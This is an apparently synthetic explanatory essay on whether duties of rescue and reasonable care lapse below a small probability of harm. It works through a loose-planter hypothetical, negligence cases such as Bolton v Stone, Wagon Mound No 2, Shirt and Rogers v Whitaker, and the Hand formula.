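# De minimis probability thresholds in duties of rescue and reasonable care

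## What a probability threshold on a duty would be

A de minimis threshold is a probability below which people may ignore a risk, or may treat it as different in kind from larger risks. Lawyers encounter the idea when they ask whether someone should have guarded against an unlikely accident, and regulators when they decide which traces of a carcinogen to leave unregulated. Moral philosophers ask how much we must do for people who are probably in no danger, and decision theorists ask whether a rational person may treat a very small probability as zero. The question also arises in AI, where the possible harms are very large and people disagree about how likely they are. In each field, some people hold that a duty to prevent harm lapses once the harm is improbable enough.

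Suppose a homeowner has fixed a heavy planter to her balcony, above a pavement, and one bracket has worked loose. If she leaves it, there is a one-in-a-million chance that the planter will fall and kill somebody. Refixing it would take an hour and remove that chance. Does she have any duty to do it?

People knowingly run risks of about one in a million. Spiegelhalter and Pearson (2010), in *Understanding uncertainty*, describe the micromort, a unit equal to a one-in-a-million chance of death, which the engineer Ronald Howard suggested. The usual figure for a general anaesthetic, excluding the operation, is a 1 in 100,000 chance of death, or ten micromorts. Scientific American's *The Creepy Calculus of Measuring Death Risk* gives a figure of seven micromorts for running a marathon.

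Everyday habits don't clearly settle the homeowner's case. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* cites an example from the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill: cyclists have about a one-in-a-million chance of dying for every 35 miles they ride, yet wearing a helmet seems sensible. In *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk*, Martin Smith (2022) imagines finding an ingredient missing while he cooks and wondering whether to drive to the shops. He would consider the time and whether the shops were open, but probably wouldn't think seriously about the chance of causing a fatal accident on a short, familiar drive. However, putting on a helmet takes seconds, while giving up the drive could leave him without dinner, so the two habits may differ only in how burdensome the precaution is.

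### Care and rescue

Two people could deal with the planter. One is the homeowner, who put it there. The other is a neighbour who had no part in that but notices the loose bracket from the pavement, and could spend an hour tracking her down and getting it fixed. The probability of harm, the effort needed to prevent it and the possible victim are the same for both, yet the law treats them very differently.

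The homeowner's duty is one of reasonable care, the ordinary standard of negligence law. Jane Stapleton's *The Risk Architecture of the Restatement (Third) of Torts* (2009) examines how a 2005 draft of the American Law Institute's summary of tort law determines when a duty exists. Courts presume a duty when a person's conduct creates a risk of physical harm (section 7) and no duty when it does not (section 37). The draft never defined "creating a risk", so Stapleton reconstructed a definition from its examples, which include driving a car, serving alcohol to guests and installing building material. On her reading, conduct creates a risk when it is an affirmative act that exposes other people to more total physical risk than they would have faced without it.

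That definition sets no minimum size, so a one-in-a-million increase counts. Stapleton adds that a person can create a risk that no one is in a position to know about. Someone who touched another's hand in 1609 may have passed on an infection that no doctor of the time could have explained. So a small probability can excuse the homeowner only later in the inquiry, when a court asks whether she behaved reasonably. Under the draft's comments, no one can breach the duty unless the risk is objectively foreseeable.

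The homeowner might reply that she secured the planter carefully years ago and has done nothing since. Stapleton thinks the draft handles this sort of case badly. She gives the example of a shopkeeper who locks a gun in a box on a high shelf and leaves it there. Under the draft, an affirmative act triggers the duty, and the shopkeeper does nothing further after the first day. Stapleton has no doubt that courts would still find that the shopkeeper has a duty, whatever the draft implies, and a planter over a pavement looks similar.

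The neighbour is a possible rescuer. Stapleton reports a virtually universal consensus in common-law countries that a stranger who finds a baby drowning in a puddle has no legal duty to lift it out. Most people would still think him a monster for walking on, because they accept a moral duty of rescue, which requires saving others from serious harm when one can do so with only a modest sacrifice. That is the only duty at issue for the neighbour. But the baby will certainly die if the stranger walks on, whereas the pedestrian under the balcony will almost certainly be fine. Perhaps the neighbour owes the pedestrian a millionth of the effort he would owe the baby, or perhaps he owes nothing. Only the second answer involves a threshold.

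### From trifling losses to improbable ones

The name comes from a legal maxim, *de minimis non curat lex*, meaning "the law does not concern itself with trifles." In *De Minimis Non Curat Lex?*, William Miller (2024) writes that the maxim is apparently a late medieval alteration of an older saying about the praetor, a Roman magistrate. He also thinks it misdescribes the law, a good portion of which deals with little things.

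The trifles in the *de minimis* maxim are small stakes. Bentham, in *Of the Influence of Time and Place in Matters of Legislation*, complained that lawyers used it to shut out claims of ten pounds or less, a sum on which a family could live for half a year. His complaint was about the size of the loss, not its probability. *Dealing with Uncertainty About Risk in Risk Management*, a 1986 National Academies chapter, gives the similar example of a police officer who lets a driver off for exceeding the limit by one mile an hour. Regulators later applied the phrase to small probabilities of serious losses, such as a one-in-a-million chance of death.

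Writers on risk still disagree about what must be small for a risk to count as de minimis. *Against the De Minimis Principle* (Lundgren and Stefánsson 2020) contrasts Martin Peterson's definition, on which a risk is de minimis if its probability falls below some level, however severe the harm, with Joseph Fiksel's, which applies the level to the risk's expected value and so takes severity into account. An accident that had the planter's one-in-a-million odds but would kill a million people could be de minimis on Peterson's definition and not on Fiksel's, because the expected number of deaths is one. From here on, this report discusses thresholds on probability, because a duty that lapses when the expected harm is small may need no special rule to explain it.

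*Why De Minimis?*, by the legal scholar Matthew Adler (2007), gives the most careful account of what such a threshold involves. Adler defines a de minimis test as any part of a procedure for choosing policies in which the decision-maker determines whether the probability of some outcome is above or below a low threshold, and the answer is relevant "in some way" to the choice. The definition is deliberately broad. It covers the numerical cut-offs that American agencies apply to cancer risks, but also an instruction to ignore a hazard if one is "reasonably certain" that it will do no harm, which contains no number. It also covers the practice of building a levee to hold the flood that has a 1% chance of being exceeded in any year, while leaving bigger floods out of the design. The probability can be a measured frequency or somebody's degree of belief. For the loose bracket it would have to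 be a degree of belief, because there are no statistics on her balcony.

Adler had government agencies in mind, though he notes that his analysis extends to other bodies. It also carries over easily to a single person's duties. A threshold on a duty is a low probability below which the person's obligation changes in some way.

### Which probability, and whose

Adler distinguishes simple from incremental probability. A simple probability is the chance that an outcome occurs, given some act. An incremental probability is the difference between two simple probabilities. In his example, Jim's chance of getting cancer is 0.01 without exposure to a certain toxin and 0.0101 with it. The simple probability of cancer given exposure is 0.0101, and the incremental probability is 0.0001, or one in ten thousand.

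Suppose the threshold is one in a thousand. If it applies to the incremental probability, the toxin falls below it and the polluter can ignore the risk to Jim. If it applies to the simple probability, Jim's chance of cancer is about ten times the threshold with or without the toxin, so the result doesn't depend on what the polluter does. Adler mentions that describing the outcome causally avoids this problem. "The toxin gives Jim cancer" has its own simple probability, which can be small even when "Jim gets cancer" is fairly likely.

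The distinction hardly matters for the planter, because refixing the bracket reduces the chance of this accident to roughly zero. It matters a great deal when someone can only slightly reduce a large danger. A donor to a flood-defence fund may face a one-in-a-hundred chance of a flood and reduce that chance by one part in a billion. Anyone who calls this contribution "too improbable to matter" is applying a threshold to the increment. A threshold on the simple probability would leave the flood well within the range people must take seriously.

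Whether the risk from the bracket is below a threshold can also depend on whether the homeowner counts it by the year or over the life of the balcony. A chance of one in a million a year becomes about twenty in a million over twenty years, and she needs only one hour on the ladder either way.

The number of people at risk also matters. Individual risk is the probability that a given person comes to harm. Population risk is the expected number of people harmed, which is the sum of individual risks over everyone exposed. In the National Academies chapter's example, a one-in-a-million yearly risk of death for each of 1,000 people produces 0.001 expected deaths a year, or one every thousand years. The same individual risk for all 230 million people then living in the United States produces 230 expected deaths a year. A rule based only on individual risk would treat the two cases alike, although,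 according to the chapter, common sense supports spending far more to save 230 lives than to save a thousandth of one.

The planter case can also shift between these descriptions. If only one person uses the pavement, that person's risk of death is one in a million. If a thousand people use it equally, each faces a risk of one in a billion, but the chance that somebody dies is the same. An individual-risk threshold between those figures would require the homeowner to fix the bracket on a quiet street but not on a busy one, which seems backwards.

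However, a larger number of people at risk strengthens the case for a precaution only if the total effort it requires does not grow in proportion. Suppose a million homeowners have the same loose bracket, so that one death is expected. If each must spend an hour, they spend a million hours in total, about 114 years, and the time spent per expected life saved is the same as it was for one balcony. Suppose instead that the manufacturer could have removed the fault with one hour's work on the design. That hour would have saved one expected life, and it would be hard to defend skipping it on the ground that each bracket was so unlikely to fail.

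### What the threshold would do

These comparisons of costs with chances rely on expected value. The expected value of an act is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A one-in-a-million chance of losing forty years of life, or about 350,000 hours, therefore counts as a loss of about 21 minutes.

On that crude scale, the homeowner's repair takes more time than it saves, though not by a wide margin. An hour on a ladder is not the same as an hour lost from her life, and if she counts it as less than a third as bad, the repair is worth doing.

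Adler uses expected value to show how foreign a threshold is to this way of reasoning. Let *p* be the probability of some outcome, given an act. The expected value of the act is then

*p* × (average value if the outcome occurs) + (1 − *p*) × (average value if it does not).

As *p* falls, the first term loses weight in proportion, but the weight never reaches zero, however small *p* gets. The formula is the same for one in ten as for one in ten billion. If two acts differ only in *p*, their expected values differ by the incremental probability (the difference in *p*) multiplied by what is at stake. A smaller increment gives a smaller reason to act, but still some reason. A theorist who wants a threshold has to add it to the formula, and it could serve at least three different purposes.

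The threshold might govern what the homeowner thinks about. She would exclude the possible death before comparing anything, as Smith does with the car accident. Mumpower's *An Analysis of the de minimis Strategy for Risk Management* (1986) describes the strategy as treating risks below the threshold as trivial and dropping them from further consideration. Lundgren and Stefánsson warn against confusing this with accepting a risk. A patient who takes a drug with common side effects because the benefit is large has accepted the risk after thinking about it, whereas a de minimis risk is never weighed. This can have odd results: if the planter also has a one-in-twenty chance of wrecking a parked car, the homeowner should probably fix it, but she would be doing so for the sake of the car.

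A threshold could instead end the duty without ruling out consideration of the risk. The homeowner could still take the pedestrian into account, and fixing the bracket would still be a good thing to do, but nobody could demand it of her. In the shortest procedure Adler describes, regulators permit a hazard if the probability of harm is below the threshold and otherwise ban it. The claim that the duty ends is strong because it holds however small the burden of the precaution. The homeowner would have no duty to tighten the bracket even if it took ten seconds. Defending this claim requires an account of what people can claim from one another, and Adler argues that the obvious candidates, theories of rights and of social contracts, do not support it.

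The third possibility, a much weaker one, is that the threshold may be a shortcut to the answer that a full weighing would have given. The National Academies chapter concedes that many of the risks a de minimis rule would exclude are unlikely to face regulation under any approach, in which case the rule "would make no difference". Lundgren and Stefánsson, crediting Mumpower, note that for the shortcut and the full calculation to agree, tiny probabilities would have to be sufficiently more expensive to eliminate than larger ones. That may often be true of chemical residues, but it is not true of helmets.

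Adler's ideal decision-maker, who calculates instantly and without using any resources, would have no reason to take shortcuts. Real agencies have limited time and staff, and Adler accepts that some tests may be justified for them, but he objects that nobody has a good method for telling which. Shortcuts can also help where a statute forbids trading safety against cost. According to the National Academy of Engineering's *De Minimis Risk and Conflicting Social Objectives* (1986), a de minimis rule lets an agency drop trivial risks that a literal reading of such a statute would oblige it to regulate.

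People who say that a one-in-a-million risk is not worth bothering about are often right about the particular case, and often because the precaution is too burdensome for the benefit it brings. We can test whether they also believe in a probability threshold by keeping the probability fixed and cutting the time needed to fix the bracket from an hour to ten seconds, or by putting a crowd under the balcony where the planter could fall. Anyone who then wants the bracket fixed was weighing the risk against the burden of preventing it, rather than applying a threshold.

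## When negligence law lets a small risk be ignored

A low probability can defeat a negligence claim on more than one element. In *Developments in the law relating to medical negligence* (2015), Kiefel, then a judge of the High Court of Australia, listed what the claimant must prove: that the defendant owed them a duty of care and breached it by a negligent act or omission, and that the breach caused damage.

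According to the Australian Treasury's 2002 reform report, *Law of Negligence Review*, foreseeability helps determine whether the defendant owed a duty, whether they breached it, and whether the damage is too "remote" (too unforeseeable in kind) for them to have to pay for it.

For the homeowner with the loose planter, the low probability of harm matters mostly at the breach stage. Gilles (2002), in *The Emergence of Cost-Benefit Balancing in English Negligence Law*, divides that stage into foreseeability (would a reasonable person have recognised the risk?) and avoidability (what would that person have done about it?). If the risk was not foreseeable, she could have left the bracket alone even if tightening it took ten seconds. If it was foreseeable, she can still argue that an hour on a ladder was too much to ask to prevent such an unlikely accident.

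Courts used to find quite readily that a harm was not reasonably foreseeable. In some older English cases, Gilles finds, "reasonably foreseeable" meant something like "probable", and relatively few claimants met that standard. In *Pearson v Cox*, a nineteenth-century case, workmen in a house had balanced a straightedge on a plank. One of them shook the plank, and the tool fell on someone passing in the street. The claim failed because, in Lord Justice Brett's words, "a man need not guard against highly improbable accidents."

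English rulings on when a small risk can be ignored are easier to follow than American ones, because English judges decide nearly all civil cases without a jury and write out their reasons. Most American negligence cases end in a jury verdict that gives no reasons.

### Six balls in 28 years

On 9 August 1947, a batsman at Cheetham Hill hit a cricket ball out of the ground, and it struck Miss Stone, who was standing in the road outside her house. She sued the club and won in the Court of Appeal. In *Bolton v Stone* (1951), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, reversed that decision.

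Lord Porter set out the facts. The club had played on the ground since about 1864, and a builder had laid out the road in 1910. The fence was seven feet high, but because the ground sloped upwards its top stood about 17 feet above the pitch. The ball travelled 78 yards to the fence and just under 100 yards in all before it hit Miss Stone. Two members of more than 30 years' standing said that they had never seen a hit like it there. About six balls had reached the road in 28 years, according to the judges who reconsidered the case in 1966, though Lord Porter gave the figure as six in 38 years.

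Miss Stone argued that a single ball hit into the road was enough to warn the club. Lord Porter replied that there also had to be "sufficient probability" of an injury "to lead a reasonable man to anticipate it". If a bare possibility were enough, he said, nobody could safely drive a car or fly an aeroplane. He admitted that the comparison was imperfect, because a driver does everything possible to avoid a crash, whereas a batsman wants to hit the ball out of the ground. Lord Oaksey thought that life would be almost impossible for anyone who took precautions against every foreseeable risk.

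Six balls in 28 years is about one every five years. If one such ball in a thousand hit somebody on a quiet road, an injury would happen about once in 4,700 years. The one-in-a-thousand figure is a guess, but Lord Reid, who heard the case, later gave the interval as "so many thousand years". At that rate, the yearly chance of an injury is still about 200 times the one-in-a-million chance of a death under the balcony, although most people hit by a cricket ball survive.

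The Lords agreed on the result for different reasons. Gilles reads the majority as holding that the injury was not reasonably foreseeable, so they never had to ask what a reasonable club would have done about it. Lord Reid thought the accident was readily foreseeable but very unlikely. He asked whether the risk was so small that a reasonable man, thinking only about safety, would have taken no steps to prevent it. He would consider how remote the chance was and how badly a ball might hurt someone, but he refused to consider how difficult prevention would be. In his view, if the club couldn't play cricket there without creating a substantial risk, it shouldn't play there at all.

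Taken alone, Lord Reid's speech in *Bolton* describes a real threshold. The club may ignore a risk that is not "substantial", but it must remove a substantial one or stop playing, whatever the cost. (Because he took severity into account, his threshold is closer to Fiksel's definition of de minimis than to Peterson's.) But if cost is irrelevant both above and below the threshold, a club would have no duty to remove a small risk even if it could do so for free. The ten-second bracket raised the same problem, and Lord Reid had to address it in a later case about burning oil.

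### Oil on the water

Lord Reid also delivered the judgment in *Overseas Tankship v. Miller Steamship Co. (Wagon Mound No. 2)* (1966), an appeal from New South Wales to the Privy Council, a court in London. In October 1951 engineers on the ship *Wagon Mound* carelessly let a large quantity of furnace oil overflow into Sydney Harbour. It drifted to a wharf where welders were repairing two other ships. The wharf's manager saw the thick oil, stopped the work and asked for advice, then restarted the work after being assured that it was safe. Two days after the spill the oil caught fire, most likely because hot metal fell on something flammable floating in it.

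The wharf's owners had already sued over the same fire and lost. The trial judge in their case found that the people responsible for the ship could not reasonably have known that this oil would burn on water. The owners of the two damaged ships obtained a different finding in their own claim because they offered different evidence. Proving that the ship's engineers should have foreseen a fire could have hurt the wharf's owners, because their own manager had restarted the welding and the defence could have replied that he should have foreseen it too. At that time any contributory negligence defeated a claim completely in New South Wales.

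So the courts found the same fire unforeseeable in one case and foreseeable in the other. In court, foreseeability is a finding about what a competent person in the defendant's position ought to have known, and it depends on what each party proves.

In the second case the trial judge, Justice Walsh, found that the ship's officers would have regarded the oil as very difficult to ignite on water, and that such fires had probably been very rare in their experience. If they had thought about a fire, they would have considered it possible only in very exceptional circumstances. He called the chance remote and concluded that the damage was not reasonably foreseeable.

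The Privy Council accepted the findings but rejected the conclusion. Lord Reid explained that the cases before *Bolton* fell into two classes. In some, the risk was physically impossible or so far-fetched that no reasonable man would have paid attention to it. In others, the risk was "real and substantial", and a reasonable man would have taken the necessary steps to eliminate it. The risk from the cricket ball fell between these classes. It was real, because balls did reach the road and people did walk along it, but it was tiny.

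Lord Reid said this did not mean that people may always neglect a risk of that size. A reasonable man would neglect it only if he had "some valid reason for doing so", such as the considerable expense of eliminating it. Lord Reid also thought that Miss Stone would have won if playing cricket there had been unlawful. In 1951 he had refused to consider the cost of prevention, but he now used it to help explain why the club had been entitled to do nothing.

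The ship's engineer had no good reason to ignore the small risk of fire. Discharging the oil was an offence and wasted a lot of money, and he had ample time to notice the overflow and stop it. If a fire started, serious damage was very likely. A reasonable man would not neglect a real risk when removing it "presented no difficulty, involved no disadvantage, and required no expense". The defendants therefore had to pay the £80,000 and £1,000 that the trial judge had awarded.

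The Wagon Mound (No 2) shows that a duty to take a precaution can remain when the risk is small and the precaution is no burden. The case is extreme, though, because stopping the leak would have saved money. The judgment therefore gives little guidance on precautions that cost something, and Lord Reid offered no scale for weighing that cost against a small risk.

Tort lawyers also disagree about which stage of a claim the reasoning belongs to. Nobody doubted that spilling the oil was careless. The issue was remoteness, meaning whether the ship's side had to pay for a fire as well as for pollution. In a 2008 email exchange among tort lawyers, Lewis Klar argued that if judges decide remoteness by looking at probability, severity and the cost of precautions, remoteness becomes part of breach. Robert Stevens disagreed, because a court still has to ask separately whether the defendant wronged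 the claimant and how much of the resulting loss he must bear. For small risks this matters less than it might seem, because later judges treated the distinction between real and far-fetched risks as part of breach.

### Do substantial risks have to be removed at any cost?

On one reading, Lord Reid kept a second, much higher threshold. In *The refreshing SCC*, a message in the same exchange, Wright (2008) sorts risks into three bands. Nobody need guard against fantastic risks. Exposing someone to a small but real risk is usually not negligent, although it may be if the defendant has no valid reason for it. Exposing someone to a substantial risk is negligent however expensive it would be to avoid. Wright adds an exception for risks that directly or indirectly benefit the people exposed to them, which would presumably cover ordinary driving.

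If Wright is correct, a heavy cost could excuse the defendant when the risk is just below "substantial", but no cost could once a tiny increase in probability made the risk substantial.

Gilles agrees with Wright about what Lord Reid meant, but not about what English judges later did. He counts six occasions between 1951 and 1966 when the House of Lords endorsed and used cost-benefit balancing, roughly the approach Americans call the Hand formula. Lord Reid balanced in all six. None of those decisions confined balancing to small risks, and Gilles found no English case in which a judge relied on the *Wagon Mound* judgment for the stricter rule. This is fairly strong evidence that the upper threshold never became established in English law. Gilles also notes that judges outside workplace cases can ask what a reasonable person would have done without mentioning costs. When they do balance, they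 do it by impression and in words rather than figures. If he had to choose one formula for English law, he would say that people must take precautions whose costs are not disproportionate to their benefits.

### "Far-fetched or fanciful"

Australian judges developed the lower threshold furthest. The leading case is *Wyong Shire Council v Shirt* (1980) 146 CLR 40. According to lawlife's summary, an inexperienced water-skier saw signs around a channel that read "deep water" and took them to mean that the water in front of them was deep. He had an accident there that left him quadriplegic, and he sued the council and the water-skiing club. The jury found for him, and the High Court upheld the verdict four to one.

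Justice Mason set out two steps. The first is to ask whether a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have foreseen a risk of injury to the claimant, or to a class of people that includes the claimant. Even an extremely unlikely risk can meet this test, because any risk that is "not far-fetched or fanciful" is real and therefore foreseeable. The second is to ask how a reasonable person would have responded, considering the size of the risk, its probability, the expense, difficulty and inconvenience of addressing it, and any conflicting responsibilities.

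Critics called the first step too undemanding. It rarely stops a claim, probably in part because courts hear about a risk only after an accident, when it is hard to call the risk fanciful. The Australian Treasury's review panel thought that lower courts were finding that a risk was not far-fetched and then going straight to a verdict of negligence, without giving proper weight to the cost of precautions and the other factors in the second step.

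Judges may well have been treating a foreseeable risk as enough to establish breach, but Justice Mason expressly said that foreseeability does not settle that question. If judges were skipping the weighing that should come next, a stricter foreseeability test would spare some defendants, but it wouldn't make them do the weighing in the remaining cases.

The High Court declined to abandon the *Shirt* test in *New South Wales v Fahy* (2007), in which a police officer developed post-traumatic stress disorder after helping a stabbing victim without support from colleagues nearby. The court narrowly ruled for the state. According to a commentary in the ODG archive, a collection of emails among private-law scholars, four of the seven judges said that *Shirt* was correct, and a fifth rejected the challenge without giving her own view of the test. The other two, Justices Callinan and Heydon, still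 opposed it.

### "Not insignificant"

By then legislatures had already acted. After rising insurance costs prompted an inquiry, New South Wales passed its Civil Liability Act in 2002, and the other states and territories followed. Mondaq's *Section 5B(1) of the Civil Liability Act*, a lawyers' commentary, explains that in New South Wales a person is not negligent in failing to take precautions against a risk unless the risk was foreseeable and "not insignificant", and a reasonable person would have taken those precautions in the circumstances.

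The requirement that a risk be "not insignificant" is the nearest that negligence law comes to an explicit de minimis rule. It is a separate condition, so a defendant who fails to guard against an insignificant risk is not negligent even if the precaution would have been trivial. Victoria's version, as given in student notes on StudentVIP, says that insignificant risks include far-fetched or fanciful ones but are not limited to them. The threshold must therefore be at least a little higher than the old one, which excluded only far-fetched or fanciful risks. All other risks count as "not insignificant", so a risk can meet the requirement without being significant.

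Judges have treated the change as small. In *Shaw v Thomas* (2010), about a ten-year-old boy who fell while climbing down from a top bunk, the New South Wales Court of Appeal held that the new standard was only "slightly more demanding" than *Shirt*, according to Mondaq's *Nature of duty of care owed by occupiers of domestic premises*. Mondaq's *McDonald v Shoalhaven City Council [2013] NSWCA 81* reports that the same court described the difference in almost the same terms in a 2013 case. Sparke Helmore's *Court of Appeal considers risk of harm* describes a case in which a child leaned on the edge of a table, which fell and cut her forehead. An expert gave unchallenged evidence that very modest force could topple the table, and the court agreed that the risk was not insignificant.

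In a case about someone who tripped on wire mesh, discussed in Mondaq's *Householders liability trip and fall on wire mesh*, the court held that the relevant risk includes all the harm that the missing precaution might cause to anyone the defendant owes a duty to, not only the type of injury the claimant suffered. The homeowner with the planter therefore couldn't rely only on the one-in-a-million chance of a death, and would have to add the chance that the planter broke somebody's shoulder. The court also judged the risk as it stood when the defendant left the mesh there, which gives some protection against hindsight.

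Courts have also resisted the opposite mistake of treating every affordable precaution as compulsory. The commentary on section 5B warns that judges may not turn a duty to take reasonable care into a duty to avoid any risk "by all reasonably affordable means". This is in slight tension with the *Wagon Mound* case. The two are compatible if "affordable" covers precautions that take real expense or effort, since the ship's engineer faced neither. A homeowner who could fix the bracket in ten seconds would be in much the same position as the engineer. If the repair took an hour, she could fairly say that she had the time but that reasonable care did not require her to spend it.

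### What the threshold is

Negligence law contains a de minimis threshold, in Adler's broad sense. Under the common law, a person may ignore a risk, however cheap and easy the precaution, if a reasonable person in the same position would have dismissed it as far-fetched. The Australian statutes raise the threshold slightly, so that a person may also ignore insignificant risks. Courts weigh any larger risk against the burden of preventing it. A low probability then counts in the defendant's favour, but it isn't enough to defeat the claim unless the precaution would have involved some cost or inconvenience.

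None of these judgments or statutes gives a number for the threshold, and the few reference points the judges give are all above it. Lord Reid thought the cricket accident was plainly foreseeable even though it might happen only once in thousands of years.

"Far-fetched" also seems to mean more than "very improbable". A planter falling from a loose bracket is an ordinary sort of accident, and anyone who saw the bracket could explain how it would happen. The homeowner would struggle to call the risk fanciful, even if its probability were one in a million. Brett would probably have excused her in the nineteenth century, but a court today would be more likely to look at how long the repair took.

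### One in 14,000

The clearest case of a very low probability creating a duty comes from medicine. *Rogers v. Whitaker* (1992), decided by the High Court of Australia, concerned Maree Whitaker, who had been almost blind in her right eye since an injury at the age of nine. An eye surgeon, Christopher Rogers, advised an operation to improve the eye's appearance and probably restore some of its sight. He operated with proper skill, but she developed sympathetic ophthalmia, an inflammation that spread to her good eye and destroyed its sight. The condition occurred after about one such procedure in 14,000, and slightly more often in patients with an earlier injury like hers. It did not always cause blindness, so her chance of losing sight in the second eye was lower still. Rogers had not warned her of the risk, which he said had not come to his mind, and she received $808,564.38 in damages.

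Rogers relied on a rule from the English case of *Bolam*, under which a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion accepts what he did. Several reputable doctors had said that they wouldn't have warned her either. The court refused to apply that rule to the information a doctor gives a patient. The patient decides whether to have an operation, and what she needs to know to decide is generally not a question of medical skill. A doctor must warn of a "material" risk, meaning one that a reasonable person in the patient's position would be likely to consider significant, or that the doctor knows or should know this patient would.

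Several facts made a one-in-14,000 risk material in Rogers v Whitaker. Other complications were more common, but sympathetic ophthalmia was the only one that could leave Whitaker blind in both eyes. The operation was elective. She had questioned Rogers "incessantly" about complications, and the day before surgery she asked whether someone could cover her good eye to protect it. She never asked whether operating on one eye could harm the other. Some doctors thought she had to ask that exact question before she was owed the answer, a view the judges found curious.

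The ease of giving a warning surely helps to explain why the result seems right, although the judges did not rest the duty on it. The trial judge found that the patient would have refused the operation if warned, so a sentence from the surgeon would have been enough to prevent the injury. Justice Gaudron, who wrote separately, applied the ordinary threshold, under which a doctor must warn of real and foreseeable risks but not of those that are "far-fetched or fanciful".

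Courts have also found no liability where the risk was much larger. In the English case of *Sidaway*, a spinal operation carried a 1 to 2% risk of damage to the spinal column and nerve roots, at least 140 times the risk in *Rogers*. The patient lost, partly because she had no reliable evidence that her surgeon had failed to warn her, and most of the Lords held that the *Bolam* rule governed warnings as well as treatment. Kiefel describes another Australian case, *Wallace v Kam* (2013), in which a surgeon did not mention a one-in-twenty risk of permanent paralysis. The patient suffered a different and lesser injury, and his claim failed because he would probably have accepted the risk of that injury if warned.

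Even in *Rogers*, the probability of harm alone did not create the duty. The trial judge was not satisfied that proper practice would have required a warning if Whitaker had shown no interest in the risks. The High Court suspected that the risk might have been material anyway because she had only one good eye, but she had not challenged the trial judge's finding.

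## The Hand formula and very large losses

English and Australian judges weigh a small risk against the burden of removing it without saying how much of one balances how much of the other. The American judge Learned Hand wrote the comparison as an inequality in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (2d Cir. 1947), a federal appeal about a barge that sank in New York Harbor. The inequality, known as the Hand formula, has no de minimis threshold, so a large enough loss makes even a minute probability worth guarding against.

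### The absent bargee

On 4 January 1944 the barge *Anna C* lay off a Manhattan pier with a cargo of flour and five other barges tied up outside it. A tug, the *Carroll*, came to fetch a barge from the next pier. Two men from the tug adjusted the *Anna C*'s mooring lines and cast off a rope that was in the way. Soon afterwards all six barges broke adrift. The *Anna C* hit a tanker, whose propeller broke a hole near the barge's bottom, and the barge sank at about 2:15 p.m. Two tugs nearby had pumps that could have kept it afloat, but nobody knew it was leaking. Its attendant, the bargee, had gone ashore at five o'clock the previous afternoon and had not come back.

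The court held the tug's side negligent in handling the mooring lines. Hand used his formula to decide a separate issue, whether the barge's owner should lose part of its damages because its own employee, the bargee, was away. He thought the bargee could not have stopped the barges from breaking loose, since the men from the tug would have ignored him. But a bargee on board would have found the hole and called for help. The owner therefore recovered all of its loss from the collision and two-thirds of its loss from the sinking.

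Hand went through a century of decisions about absent bargees and found no general rule in them. He explained that there could not be one, because the owner's duty depends on three variables: the probability that the barge will break away (*P*), the gravity of the resulting injury (*L*) and the burden of adequate precautions (*B*). In his words, "liability depends upon whether B is less than L multiplied by P", or

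*B* < *P* × *L*.

Hand put no figures into the formula. He observed that the danger is greater in a storm or a crowded harbour, but also that "the barge must not be the bargee's prison". He ruled only that, in a busy wartime harbour during the short days of January, the owner should have had a bargee aboard in daylight working hours unless the bargee had an excuse. The bargee in this case had made up his excuse. Hand left open whether anyone had to be aboard at night.

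### One more precaution

Hand defined *P* as the whole probability of the accident, but his own case shows that this can't be the right quantity. A bargee on board would not have made the barges less likely to break loose, only made a damaged barge less likely to sink. Wright (2003), in *Hand, Posner, and the Myth of the "Hand Formula"*, objects that Hand dwelt on the damage a loose barge might do to other vessels, which this bargee could not have prevented.

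Economists and most lawyers who use the formula now compare the cost of one more precaution with the reduction in expected loss that it brings. If *P*₀ is the probability of the accident without the precaution and *P*₁ the probability with it, leaving the precaution out is negligent when

*B* < (*P*₀ − *P*₁) × *L*.

This is the marginal version of the Hand formula, and its probability is Adler's incremental probability. Weil uses this version in *Efficiency, Fairness, and the Externalization of Reasonable Risks*, where a defendant breaches the duty of care by forgoing a precaution less burdensome than the expected harm it would have prevented. Some precautions, such as a helmet, reduce the severity of an accident rather than its probability, and for those a court would count the drop in *L* as well.

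Feldman and Kim (2005), in *The Hand Rule and United States v. Carroll Towing Co. Reconsidered*, give the example of an accident that would cost $1,000 and has a 10% chance of happening, so the expected loss is $100. The potential victim can halve that chance for $40. Doing so would reduce the expected loss by $50, so the victim is negligent not to spend the $40.

Suppose the same measure cost $70. Under the original formula, a court would fault the victim for not taking it, because $70 is less than the whole $100 expected loss, even though the measure would reduce that loss by only $50. The original formula can also be too lenient. If a defendant could eliminate the risk with a package of measures costing $120, the package would fail the test, and he might claim that he need do nothing, even if spending the first $10 would have removed most of the danger.

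The marginal version becomes more complicated when several people can reduce the same risk. In Feldman and Kim's example, the expected loss is $100 and the potential injurer can eliminate the risk for $60. If the victim has done nothing, the injurer is negligent not to spend the $60. If the victim has already spent $40 on precautions, only $50 of expected loss remains, and the injurer can reasonably do nothing. Many economists avoid making the injurer's negligence depend on what the victim has done by judging each party as if the other had behaved efficiently. The cheapest arrangement here is for the injurer to spend $60 and the victim nothing, so under this approach the injurer is negligent either way. Feldman and Kim think Hand took the other party's actual behaviour as given, and they show that a court doing so can leave the parties with a needlessly costly combination of precautions.

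### From the balcony to everyone on Earth

Dividing both sides of the marginal formula by the drop in probability shows that a precaution is compulsory when *L* is greater than *B* / (*P*₀ − *P*₁). This threshold is finite for any drop above zero, so every precaution that reduces a risk at all becomes compulsory if the loss is large enough.

To compare losses of life with costs, officials use the value of a statistical life, the sum that cost-benefit analysis assigns to preventing one expected death rather than the death of an identifiable person. If 100,000 people would each pay $137 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $13.7 million to prevent one expected death. The US Department of Transportation adopted $13.7 million for 2024. At that value, a $100 precaution becomes worth taking at the following losses.

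| Drop in probability | Loss needed to justify $100 | Equivalent in deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | $100,000 | less than one |
| 1 in a million | $100 million | about 7 |
| 1 in a billion | $100 billion | about 7,300 |
| 1 in a trillion | $100 trillion | about 7.3 million |

For the homeowner with the loose planter, removing a one-in-a-million chance of a death is worth $13.70, or perhaps $15 if the risk of broken shoulders is included. If fixing the bracket takes an hour and she values her time at $20 an hour, she isn't negligent to leave it alone. If the repair takes ten seconds, it costs her about six cents, and she is plainly negligent not to make it. If the chance were one in a million every year for twenty years, the repair would be worth about $270, and she would be negligent to skip even an hour's work.

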